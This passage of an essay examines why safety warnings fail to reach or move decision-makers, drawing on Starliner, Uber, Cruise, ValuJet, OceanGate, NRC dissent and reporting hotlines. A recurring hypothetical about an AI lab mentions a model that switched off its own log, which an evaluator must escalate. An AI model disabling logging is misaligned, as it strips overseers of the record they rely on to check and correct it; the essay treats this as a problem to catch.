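1. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons.
2. They present the dispute together to the next level of management, and the level above that also receives notice.
3. The manager records a decision and gives it to the dissenter.
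4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the head of NASA.

The notice to the second level makes it harder for one manager to stop a dispute quietly, and the joint document preserves the engineer's reasons, which might otherwise be reduced to "a concern that we resolved". But the procedure starts only if someone files a formal dissent, and Boisjoly and Rocha might not have done so. Boisjoly felt he had said all he could once his managers had heard him out, and Rocha gave up after one refusal.

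### Starliner

NASA's most public test of these arrangements came in 2024. In June, Boeing's Starliner capsule took Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore to the International Space Station for a stay of about a week. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for most of the summer over whether the two astronauts should return in it.

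NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the 312-page report a year later. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the report's chapters on the organisation draw on 66 interviews with staff from line engineers to senior managers. In the passage that Roberto reproduces, the investigators found that leaders of Boeing and of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversaw Starliner, consistently signalled that they were ready to accept the risk. Others thought the leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and the investigators wrote that this perception produced "organizational silence". One interviewee recalled people asking, "Why bother?"

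That remark suggests futility more than fear. Some people kept objecting, and one said it felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had made the same complaint 38 years earlier.

The meetings made matters worse. They had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision on how to bring the crew home was made there. Technical teams said they didn't have enough time between meetings to study the data. Interviewees described yelling, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". SpaceQ (2026) lists a related finding, that overlapping roles at Boeing and in two NASA programmes left it unclear who had the authority to decide.

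NASA could have declared a mishap or a close call while the Starliner capsule was in orbit in 2024, but it did not. Its outside safety advisers concluded that this had left staff confused about priorities and about who owned the risk, SpaceQ reports. NASA had declared a close call after Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, when it also planned to interview Boeing's staff, including middle managers, about the company's culture.

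The repairs made after Columbia did not prevent any of this, and the technical authorities were among those who felt that programme leaders undervalued or ignored them. But their objections went beyond the programme. According to the investigators, intervention from outside it forced further analysis before the final decision, and NASA brought the capsule home empty in September 2024. On the way down, another thruster failed, in the part of the capsule where the crew would have sat. The investigators wrote that a crew would have died if the one remaining thruster for that direction had also failed.

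The comparison with Challenger makes the new system look a little better than it should. Engineers had one evening to make their case in 1986 and almost three months in 2024. NASA could also leave the astronauts on the station and bring them back in a SpaceX capsule, so listening to the dissenters was embarrassing and expensive but did not strand anyone permanently. The interviews also cannot show how many people kept a concern to themselves.

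The new routes had also done little about normalisation. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, said the inquiries into those flights had often stopped before finding a cause and accepted a fix or an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then agreed to fly a crew with the heating problem unresolved. The investigators said this decision mischaracterised how serious the problem was. The programme was also under persistent time pressure. It was less than six months from a planned launch for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight.

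Isaacman publicly accepted most of the criticism. He classed the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, and said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not the hardware. He promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details, and said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the thruster faults. Boeing replied that it had made substantial technical progress and "driven significant cultural changes" since the flight. Michigan Public (2026) reported 61 formal recommendations.

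The investigators traced part of the trouble to the programme's goal of having two companies able to fly astronauts, and NASA conceded that this goal had influenced engineering decisions. This cause will be hard to remove, because Isaacman and Boeing both said they still wanted two companies. As long as NASA keeps this goal, anyone who warns that Starliner isn't ready will also threaten the agency's plans, much as a warning about the O-rings threatened the shuttle's schedule.

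NASA's safety advisers listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in their report for 2025, according to NASA. In June 2026, one of them said that NASA and Boeing were still working through the issues the investigators had raised. Spaceflight Now reported in *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) that Starliner's next flight, which would be uncrewed, had no date and could be up to a year away.

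## Do fast-growing technology companies fail in the same way?

NASA is an old organisation with long chains of command and written rules for most decisions. A five-year-old company usually has shorter chains and fewer rules, and often a founder whom anyone can message. Warnings might therefore travel better there, at least until growth adds managers. Investigations into failures at four younger organisations allow a rough test of this idea: Uber's self-driving unit, the robotaxi company Cruise, the airline ValuJet, and OceanGate, which took people to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible.

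### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 with 40 experts from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics department. Within three years it had more than 1,000 employees in five cities, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). It doubled in size roughly every eight months, about as fast as Anthropic has grown since the end of 2024. The group's test cars drove themselves on public roads while a human operator watched, ready to take over. Leaders told staff to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week.

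At first each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. In autumn 2017 Uber cut this to one. It told investigators that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators in Arizona, told Wired that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". Any objections they raised at the time did not stop the change.

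On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager, sent 890 words of objections to Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his complaint that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, he wrote, and several operators seemed badly trained. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) gives more detail. One near collision had waited two weeks for a proper investigation, and when a car drove along a pavement, nobody dealt with it until Miller raised it himself. He wanted Uber to bring back the second operator, and he thought it could cut the fleet by up to 85% without slowing development, because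 the cars already collected more data than it needed.

Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator was alone, and a television show was streaming on her phone.

*Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) reports Uber's statement that a manager had replied to Miller and promised to look into his claims. After the crash, Uber added his concerns to a general safety review. Futurism's *Warning Signs* reports that the executives apparently ignored him. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both cases the cars kept running with one operator.

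Uber had 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars, and could have put two in each car the next morning by running fewer cars while somebody checked their colleague's figures. Five days is not long to check them, but Uber could act quickly when it wanted to, as it did when it stopped all its road testing the day after the crash.

Miller did not predict that the software would fail to recognise a woman with a bicycle, so his e-mail was less prophetic than it looks in hindsight. His figures may have looked exaggerated to anyone who knew only the official count. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents in 18 months, or about two a month, while Miller's rate for February implies about 14. The official count covered only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller also included damage that operators had caused.

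He was right about the operators, though. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes, along with weak risk assessment and too little protection against the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Two operators whom Uber had fired for using their phones told Wired that they would never have done so with a second person in the car. Their claim is believable, although they have an obvious interest in blaming the policy.

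The NTSB also found that a unit of 1,000 people had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations had those duties and also had to keep the cars running. In Tempe, 16 supervisors oversaw 254 operators. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video.

Some knowledge also failed to pass between teams. Operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, and their training prepared them for this. But the software could not predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk, even though the fleet had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times.

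After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department under an experienced head. It introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee report a problem and ask for testing to stop. It also began building a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years, longer than the unit had taken to grow from 40 people to 1,000.

### Cruise

Cruise, founded in 2013 and mostly owned by General Motors (GM), began a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021. Two years later it was exploring services in other American cities, Japan and Dubai. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit,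 accusing the company of failing to tell it about the dragging.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with its regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had received the information about the dragging before Cruise briefed any of the officials it met the next day.

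| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 am | Matthew Wood, director of systems integrity, tells an emergency chat channel with 77 people in it that the car moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 am | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting, where staff discuss the dragging |
| 6:25 am | The chief operating officer messages six senior leaders about it, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt |
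| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct the company's press statement |
| 9:05 am | Staff brief the mayor's office |
| 10:30 am | Staff brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator |
| 11:30 am | Staff brief the DMV |
| 12:40 pm | Engineering and safety staff ask senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they have a fix, and the leaders decide against it |

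Upward communication worked well here. Wood's finding reached the chief executive in 2 hours and 40 minutes, and no manager softened it on the way. An engineer messaged Wood during the 6 am meeting to make sure somebody would bring it up.

But no one from Cruise said in any of the three morning briefings that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then answer questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and her colleagues had drafted an answer about it. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing. At least two people recalled that he once paused the video after the first impact, took questions and never restarted it. NHTSA's officials had not seen the dragging and did not ask about it. They received the full video a few hours later.

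The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full version over a bad connection, but a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. The law firm considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise could have told the DMV what had happened.

Many people had heard about the dragging, but several things kept them from stating it plainly. Everyone was relying on the video, so no one had the job of saying it aloud. The dragging may also have been an open secret that each person expected somebody else to mention, although Quinn Emanuel did not test that explanation.

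Information also spread poorly between colleagues. Prashanthi Raman, a vice-president who briefed the mayor's office, said she had not known about the dragging before the briefing, although records list her as attending the 6 am meeting. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he attended the DMV briefing without knowing about it. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some of the staff who had to explain the accident learned about the dragging "on the fly", while they watched the video with officials. If these accounts are accurate, the figure of 100 overstates how many people understood what had happened, because it counts people who were in a meeting or a chat channel, some of whom were probably not paying full attention.

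Leaders were also preoccupied with correcting early news reports, which had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Just after midnight, the communications team had drafted a line telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The team did not yet know this was false, but its staff kept giving reporters the line well into the afternoon. By then, senior leaders had decided not to change the original statement, partly because they feared that doing so would damage the company's credibility.

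The written reports failed for more ordinary reasons. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the first report to NHTSA. A lawyer who had been at the NHTSA briefing and knew about the dragging suggested changes to the draft, but no one discussed adding it. For the second report, due after ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates and whether they had news of the woman. Someone replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that there was no news of her. The paralegal took this to answer both questions and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. The third report mentioned the dragging, after GM had pressed for it to be included.

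Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. That finding deserves less weight than the timeline because the lawyers were working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Several employees also said colleagues were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, though most had heard this secondhand. Even if no one intended to deceive the regulators, Cruise chose to prepare an answer and give it only if asked.

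The decision not to ground the fleet was a different kind of failure, or perhaps not a failure at all. Vogt and the chief operating officer heard the engineers and judged that one accident was too little data to justify a shutdown. Before the accident, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the engineers were worried about a design fault, which can exist even if it has hurt only one person. A car that could not detect a person underneath it would presumably try to pull over the next time too. Cruise later recalled its cars.

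### ValuJet

ValuJet was a low-cost American airline that began flying in October 1993. On 11 May 1996, a fire in the hold caused one of its aircraft to crash in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard.

The relevant warning came from inside the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In February 1996, staff in the FAA's maintenance division recommended that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet immediately, which would have made the airline prove again that it was fit to fly. The FAA did not do so before the crash. FlightGlobal reported that the agency did open a 120-day review that month, prompted by the airline's exceptionally fast growth and four safety incidents since the start of the year. ValuJet kept flying during the review, and crashed before the 120 days could have ended in late May at the earliest.

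Someone with authority at the FAA had therefore recognised that the growth was a risk. But the agency had set no limit on ValuJet's operations while its inspectors worked. Three days after the crash, the head of the FAA, David Hinson, told a Senate committee, "When we say an airline is safe to fly, it is safe to fly."

The FAA grounded the airline on 17 June. According to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996), inspections before and after the crash had found that ValuJet's aircraft repeatedly flew with broken or wrongly installed equipment. So the FAA held at least some of the evidence while Hinson was defending the airline in public. The inspectors' findings may have been lost on the way up to him, or he may have heard them and wrongly thought them minor. His public statements are consistent with either explanation.

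Fast growth is a plausible cause of the maintenance problems, but it explains only part of the crash. According to Lopez's summary of the NTSB's list of failures, SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had not properly prepared or labelled the oxygen generators that started the fire, and ValuJet had not supervised SabreTech. Recertification might have kept the aircraft on the ground that day, but it might not have exposed a contractor's mislabelled cargo. The NTSB also listed the FAA's failure to carry out a 1988 recommendation on smoke detectors. That recommendation was five years old when ValuJet made its first flight, so the airline's growth cannot explain why nobody acted on it.

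### OceanGate

A company can be unsafe even when it has almost no layers of management to block warnings. OceanGate, a small firm in Washington State, is an example. Its submersible, Titan, had a hull of carbon fibre instead of a stronger and more common metal. In June 2023 Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic, killing five people, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush.

Five years earlier David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, had inspected Titan and objected to the hull in writing. He also argued his case to Rush in person, and OceanGate dismissed him.

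Others besides Lochridge objected. The Coast Guard's 335-page report names Rush as a major reason for the disaster and describes repeated warnings that he ignored (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). Michigan Public reports that the findings also included a toxic work culture and a lack of certification, and that Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived. OceanGate had written safety procedures, but investigators describe "glaring disparities" between those procedures and what the company did (The Republic, *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*). The U.S. Coast Guard's announcement of the report, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), includes a statement that the deaths were preventable.

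No middle manager filtered Lochridge's warning, and Rush had five years to act on it, so a warning can fail without layers of management. Evidence from larger companies suggests that layers can also do harm, but OceanGate suggests that a short management chain has its own weakness. NASA's dissenters can now appeal level by level, whereas at OceanGate the first manager to refuse was also the chief executive. Anyone who still disagreed could leave or go to an outside authority, but Titan operated largely outside the existing rules.

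Dismissing Lochridge probably also discouraged the people who stayed from speaking up. This effect may be stronger in a small firm, because everyone knows who lost his job and why.

### Comparing the four

| | Uber's self-driving unit | Cruise | ValuJet and the FAA | OceanGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | From 40 staff to over 1,000 in three years | From its first driverless service to plans for several more cities in two years | Fast enough to help prompt a federal review | Small throughout |
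| Layers the warning had to cross | None, because Miller wrote directly to the head of the unit | Few, because chat and mass meetings bypassed them | Probably several, inside the FAA | None |
| Who received it | Seven executives and lawyers | The chief executive, other leaders and over 100 staff | FAA officials, though it is unclear how senior | The chief executive |
| What failed | Nobody acted in time | Leaders declined to ground the fleet, and staff did not tell regulators plainly | Either the warning got lost or senior officials did not act on it | The chief executive rejected it and the company dismissed the person who gave it |
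| Time between the warning and the harm | Five days | About five hours before the first briefing | About three months | Over five years |

In three of the four cases, the warning reached the people at the top. Before Challenger's launch, however, the two most senior officials in the launch chain had not heard that the contractor's engineers objected. The younger organisations were better at passing warnings up, partly because e-mail and chat let anyone reach an executive, but they failed after the warnings reached the top.

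Four notorious cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the way they became known may exaggerate it. A reporter can easily find an e-mail to seven executives after a death, but there would be no record of a warning that a team lead at Uber talked an operator out of giving. Miller's complaints suggest that warnings were lost at lower levels, since reports of the car on the pavement and the near collision had both stalled there before he wrote about them.

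### What growth explains

Growth best explains why the checks were missing. Uber's unit hired hundreds of operators before it hired anyone to run safety full time, and the FAA's review of ValuJet started more than two years after the airline's first flight. But the same gap opened at NASA without a hiring boom, when Marshall's safety workforce shrank as flights increased. The ratio of activity to checking therefore seems to matter more than headcount. Uber's miles and NASA's flights both increased faster than the capacity to examine what went wrong. An AI lab could create the same gap without adding staff if it released twice as many models with the same number of evaluators.

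Growth may also explain some of the confusion at Cruise. Different people attended each briefing, and a paralegal alone decided whether a federal report needed updating. One employee said staff had abandoned the company's emergency playbook because it took too much manual work. However, Cruise was ten years old, and the briefings began less than 12 hours after the accident, so the emergency itself could account for much of the confusion.

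Expansion plans also made these warnings harder to accept. Miller was asking Uber to shrink its fleet when leaders judged progress by miles driven. The director of the DMV was already due to visit Cruise on 3 October to discuss expanding the fleet in San Francisco. This pressure does not require growth either, since NASA faced it with both the shuttle and Starliner.

Growth explains least about why people who have received a warning fail to act on it. Rush failed to act on warnings at a small company, and NASA's managers did the same at an old agency. Uber and the FAA each promised or began a review but let the cars or aircraft keep running until it was finished. In the same way, the chief executive could take the evaluator's finding about the switched-off log seriously, order an investigation, and still release the model in ten days because the investigation had not finished.

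## Do routes around the line manager work?

The evaluator's finding has to pass three managers before it reaches the chief executive, and any of them can stop it. Many organisations therefore give staff another way to raise concerns, such as a meeting with a more senior manager, a formal dissent procedure, a hotline or a reporting office outside the company. At Uber, Robbie Miller wrote directly to the head of the unit, and his warning still failed. These routes are meant for a different group of warnings, those that managers lower down would have stopped.

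### What a second route adds

In the model of layers, 24% of warnings survive four steps if each step passes on 70%. Suppose the lab opens a second route that delivers 40% of the warnings people send through it. (Both figures are invented.) If the evaluator uses both routes and they fail independently, her warning gets lost only when both fail. The chance that it reaches the top is

1 − (0.76 × 0.60) = 0.544

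or about 54%, more than double what the line delivers alone. But the gain depends on how separate the two routes really are:

| How the second route works | Share of warnings that reach the top |
|---|---|
| It fails independently of the line | 54% |
| It delivers everything the line would have delivered, plus some others | 40% |
| It sends each concern back to the team lead, who treats it as before | 24% |

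The last arrangement occurs when hotline staff ask the manager concerned whether a complaint has merit and accept his answer. The middle one is likely when the people on both routes agree on what counts as serious.

Staff also have to be willing to use the new route. If 15% of them never would, the combined figure falls from 54% to 50%. Managers may also pass on less if they know somebody else is listening. If each step passed on 60% instead of 70%, the line would deliver 13%, though the two routes together would still deliver 48%. But if the second route delivered only 5%, the total would be 17%, which is less than the line alone delivered when each step passed on 70%. A hotline that staff don't trust can therefore do harm if managers rely on it.

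### Talking to the boss's boss

A skip-level route lets someone reach a manager above their own manager. Detert and Treviño (*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, 2010) studied how these managers affect what people say. They chose four units of a large high-tech company, some with high and others with low scores on "speak up" questions in a company survey, and conducted 89 interviews there. When employees explained why speaking up seemed dangerous or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own bosses.

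With immediate bosses, futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1, mostly because employees thought the boss had no power to act. With more senior leaders, fear was the bigger problem, and employees who expected to be ignored thought the leader wasn't interested. A skip-level meeting may therefore give employees a listener with more power to act but make them more afraid to speak. Much of the fear came from a habit of deferring to rank and had little to do with how the individual leader behaved, so a vice-president can't remove all of it by being friendly.

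A route's value also depends on which senior leader it reaches. The most influential level was the plant director in the manufacturing units and the divisional leader in research and development. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* attributes this difference to which leaders had the power to resolve the main uncertainties in each kind of work. For the evaluator, a monthly lunch with a vice-president who can't delay a release would add little.

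Detert and Treviño argue that formal arrangements such as open-door policies, hotlines and scripted skip-level meetings may even make employees feel less safe, because their existence implies that speaking up is risky. One interviewee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" The interviews are good evidence of what employees believed, but the study did not test whether more warnings got through in units that held skip-level meetings.

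*Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring results. It used data on 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units were more effective when people spoke up to the unit's leader, including people from other units who went outside their own chain of command to do so. Units were less effective when people took their concerns to coworkers, who had little power to change anything. However, that may be because a badly run unit gives coworkers more to complain about. A credit union's ordinary performance is also weak evidence of how well it would catch a rare danger.

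### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for staff who disagree with an official position of the agency. They can file a Differing Professional Opinion, while a separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. A directive from the NRC (2023) set out these steps, before a revision in March 2026:

1. The employee first discusses the disagreement informally with a supervisor or another responsible manager, unless there is a good reason not to.
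2. She files a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the danger she sees and what she would do instead. A manager can file it for her if she wants to hide her identity.
3. A programme manager outside her line screens the form within 10 business days, and may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally.
4. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. She can propose members. The chair can't be her boss or her boss's boss, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position.
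5. An office director or regional administrator, or a deputy, reads the panel's report and gives her a decision with reasons.
6. She can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

NASA's dissent procedure takes a dispute straight to the next manager up, but at the NRC a panel of people with no stake in the dispute examines it first. The panel can only make a recommendation, and an executive in the management line decides. The target was 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in all. Senior officials could act sooner if a filing seemed to involve an immediate danger, so someone in the evaluator's position would depend on them to recognise one.

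Few people use the procedure. An NRC assessment (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004, which had led to 24 decisions and one withdrawal. These totals do not show how often the dissenter won. In an agency-wide survey, only 15% of staff said they would be unwilling to file. This is encouraging, but almost all respondents were guessing, because they had never filed.

The people who had filed were less happy. Utility Dive, citing the unredacted version of an internal study of reprisals, reports that the agency surveyed filers in 2013 and 2016, and that everyone who responded in 2016 felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, the surveys were voluntary and anonymous, and fewer than a dozen people file each year. There must have been very few responses,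 and people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Feeling passed over is also weaker evidence than a comparison of promotions would be. But colleagues who hear these stories don't have that comparison either, and the stories may be enough to discourage them from filing.

The 2026 revision tried to make the process faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a new target of 11 to 21 business days for a Differing Professional Opinion. Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each dispute by safety importance. Two trial runs of the non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many of the disputes were not very significant for safety and that the agency had been slow to resolve them.

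The pressure for change came partly from a law and an executive order intended to speed up licensing. Faster answers also help dissenters, because a ruling is of little use once the decision they dispute has taken effect. The risk is that screening will give a serious concern low priority because managers already do. NASA's managers regarded the boosters as among the shuttle's least worrying parts, so a screening tool that reflected their opinion would have put the O-rings near the bottom of the list.

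### Reporting to someone outside the employer

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of a TWA airliner two months later. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United had shared information about the incident only within the company. The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following spring, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

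The rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes the names from each report and returns the strip that identifies the sender, who keeps it as a receipt. The sender also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
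- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude knows that the FAA may find out from another source. Sending a report takes a few minutes and may save the pilot's licence, so pilots have a selfish reason to report. The exclusions stop people from using a report to escape punishment for the worst conduct, and the five-year rule stops them from relying on this protection repeatedly.

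NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Two analysts read each report within five working days. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could mistake in bad weather. NASA can't order such repairs, so it relies on others to act on its alerts.

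ASRS reports can show that a hazard exists, and often how people came to make a mistake, but not how common the hazard is, because people choose whether to report. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not check whether the reports are true. The FAA's *Business Rules* says that less than 20% of reports enter the database.

Immunity would help the evaluator less, because she has broken no rule and fears getting a reputation for holding up releases. The same bargain might suit an engineer who accidentally switched off a safety check and would prefer that nobody found out.

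### When the reports arrive and nothing changes

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls there for years. Homendy (2026) describes what happened to those reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

One programme for airline pilots collected 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport in less than five years, or about 18 a year. Radar data showed helicopters on two nearby routes coming within 500 feet of an aeroplane about 67 times a year. Other programmes received reports too, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, anyone who relied on that one programme would have badly underestimated the danger.

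The airport's controllers said they felt comfortable reporting concerns, and their own confidential programme received about 40 reports a year. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing the helicopter route that the army crew later used. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why it had failed. They also asked for the danger spots to appear on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because "hotspots" on its charts referred to movements on the ground.

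NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had the data and the local recommendations but did not act on them. The controllers needed someone senior who was obliged to answer them, rather than more encouragement to speak.

Homendy also reports fear of retaliation in the FAA's air traffic organisation. Some people would talk to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. One safety specialist waited until her retirement was final before describing harassment for resisting unsafe practices. People in the same organisation evidently saw filing a confidential form as a different risk from openly arguing with a manager.

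### Authority to stop the work

The routes described so far all end with a request, but Toyota's car plants give assembly workers some authority of their own. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, which sets off a light and a sound to summon a team leader. The line keeps moving while the leader looks at the problem. If the two of them haven't fixed it by the time the car reaches a marked point, that section of the line stops until they do.

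The delay between pulling the cord and the line stopping keeps false alarms cheap. Suppose a defect that leaves the factory costs $1,000 to fix, and a pull costs $2 of the team leader's time. By the cost-loss rule, the worker should pull the cord whenever the chance of a defect is above 0.2%. If every pull immediately stopped the whole factory at a cost of $5,000, pulling would not be worthwhile even for a certain defect, and workers would need courage to do it.

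We can't tell from Toyota's success how much the cord contributes, because the company also did many other things differently from its rivals. The cord also suits problems that two people can inspect in a minute, whereas repeating the evaluator's test 400 times might take days. Technical organisations can still use Toyota's separation of a quick call for help, which anyone can make on a slight suspicion, from the disruptive halt that follows only if the problem survives a check.

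### Hotlines

A 2002 law on corporate accounting requires American public companies to provide an internal reporting system. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells such systems. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

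CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives the size of the effect in an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. The figures compare companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth:

| | Next year | Next three years |
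|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Hotlines may have caused this difference by letting managers fix problems early. But well-run companies may encourage reports and also stay out of court for other reasons. The companies that used their hotlines actively were older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used theirs less. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes the two researchers' finding that rapidly growing companies were also less likely to use theirs actively. Rapid growth could by itself lead to both more lawsuits and less use of the hotline. Stubben and Welch allowed for several such differences, but they could not assign hotlines to companies at random.

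If the number of reports mainly measured how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have ended up in court more often, but they didn't. Executives may therefore be wrong to treat a low number of hotline reports as good news.

Anonymity matters to a minority of people who report concerns. In Welch and Stubben's *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), 71.5% gave their names. Reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers explained that some employees send a vague message to see who responds, then give the details once they find someone they trust. An office that closes vague reports without talking to the sender would miss those details.

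Secondhand reports were useful too. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues) found that managers were more likely to believe and act on them than on firsthand reports. Welch and Stubben suggest that firsthand reports include more minor personal complaints, while secondhand ones more often concern serious misconduct by somebody else. Secondhand reporting could help with open secrets. If sixty people at the lab know that the model switched off its log, any of them could report it, even if the evaluator never does.

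### Training people to speak up

Teaching staff to voice concerns is easier than changing who listens to them, but it may not make them speak up more. In a randomised trial published in 2016, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on challenging colleagues. In simulated operations afterwards, those who had attended spoke up no more than those who had not.

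One workshop for one profession is limited evidence, and longer training might work better. But the result fits the research on fear and futility, since a workshop reduces neither if participants go back to working under the same surgeon.

### What a bypass can damage

Going around a manager can leave them unaware of a problem they are supposed to manage. This happened to Arnold Aldrich at NASA when the Marshall Space Flight Center briefed headquarters directly. The usual remedy is to inform the skipped manager as well, but that is unsafe for the person who raised the concern if it is about that manager. The organisation then has to choose between keeping the manager informed and protecting the person who spoke.

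Bypasses also attract reports unrelated to danger. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% of reports concerned human-resources issues such as harassment or discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Many of the human-resources reports are serious, but they need different investigators. Stubben and Welch also note that an employee who expects to be dismissed might file a frivolous report to gain legal protection. The NRC sends grievances and allegations of misconduct elsewhere to keep them out of its dissent panels. Without such sorting, a technical warning could wait for weeks behind personnel disputes.

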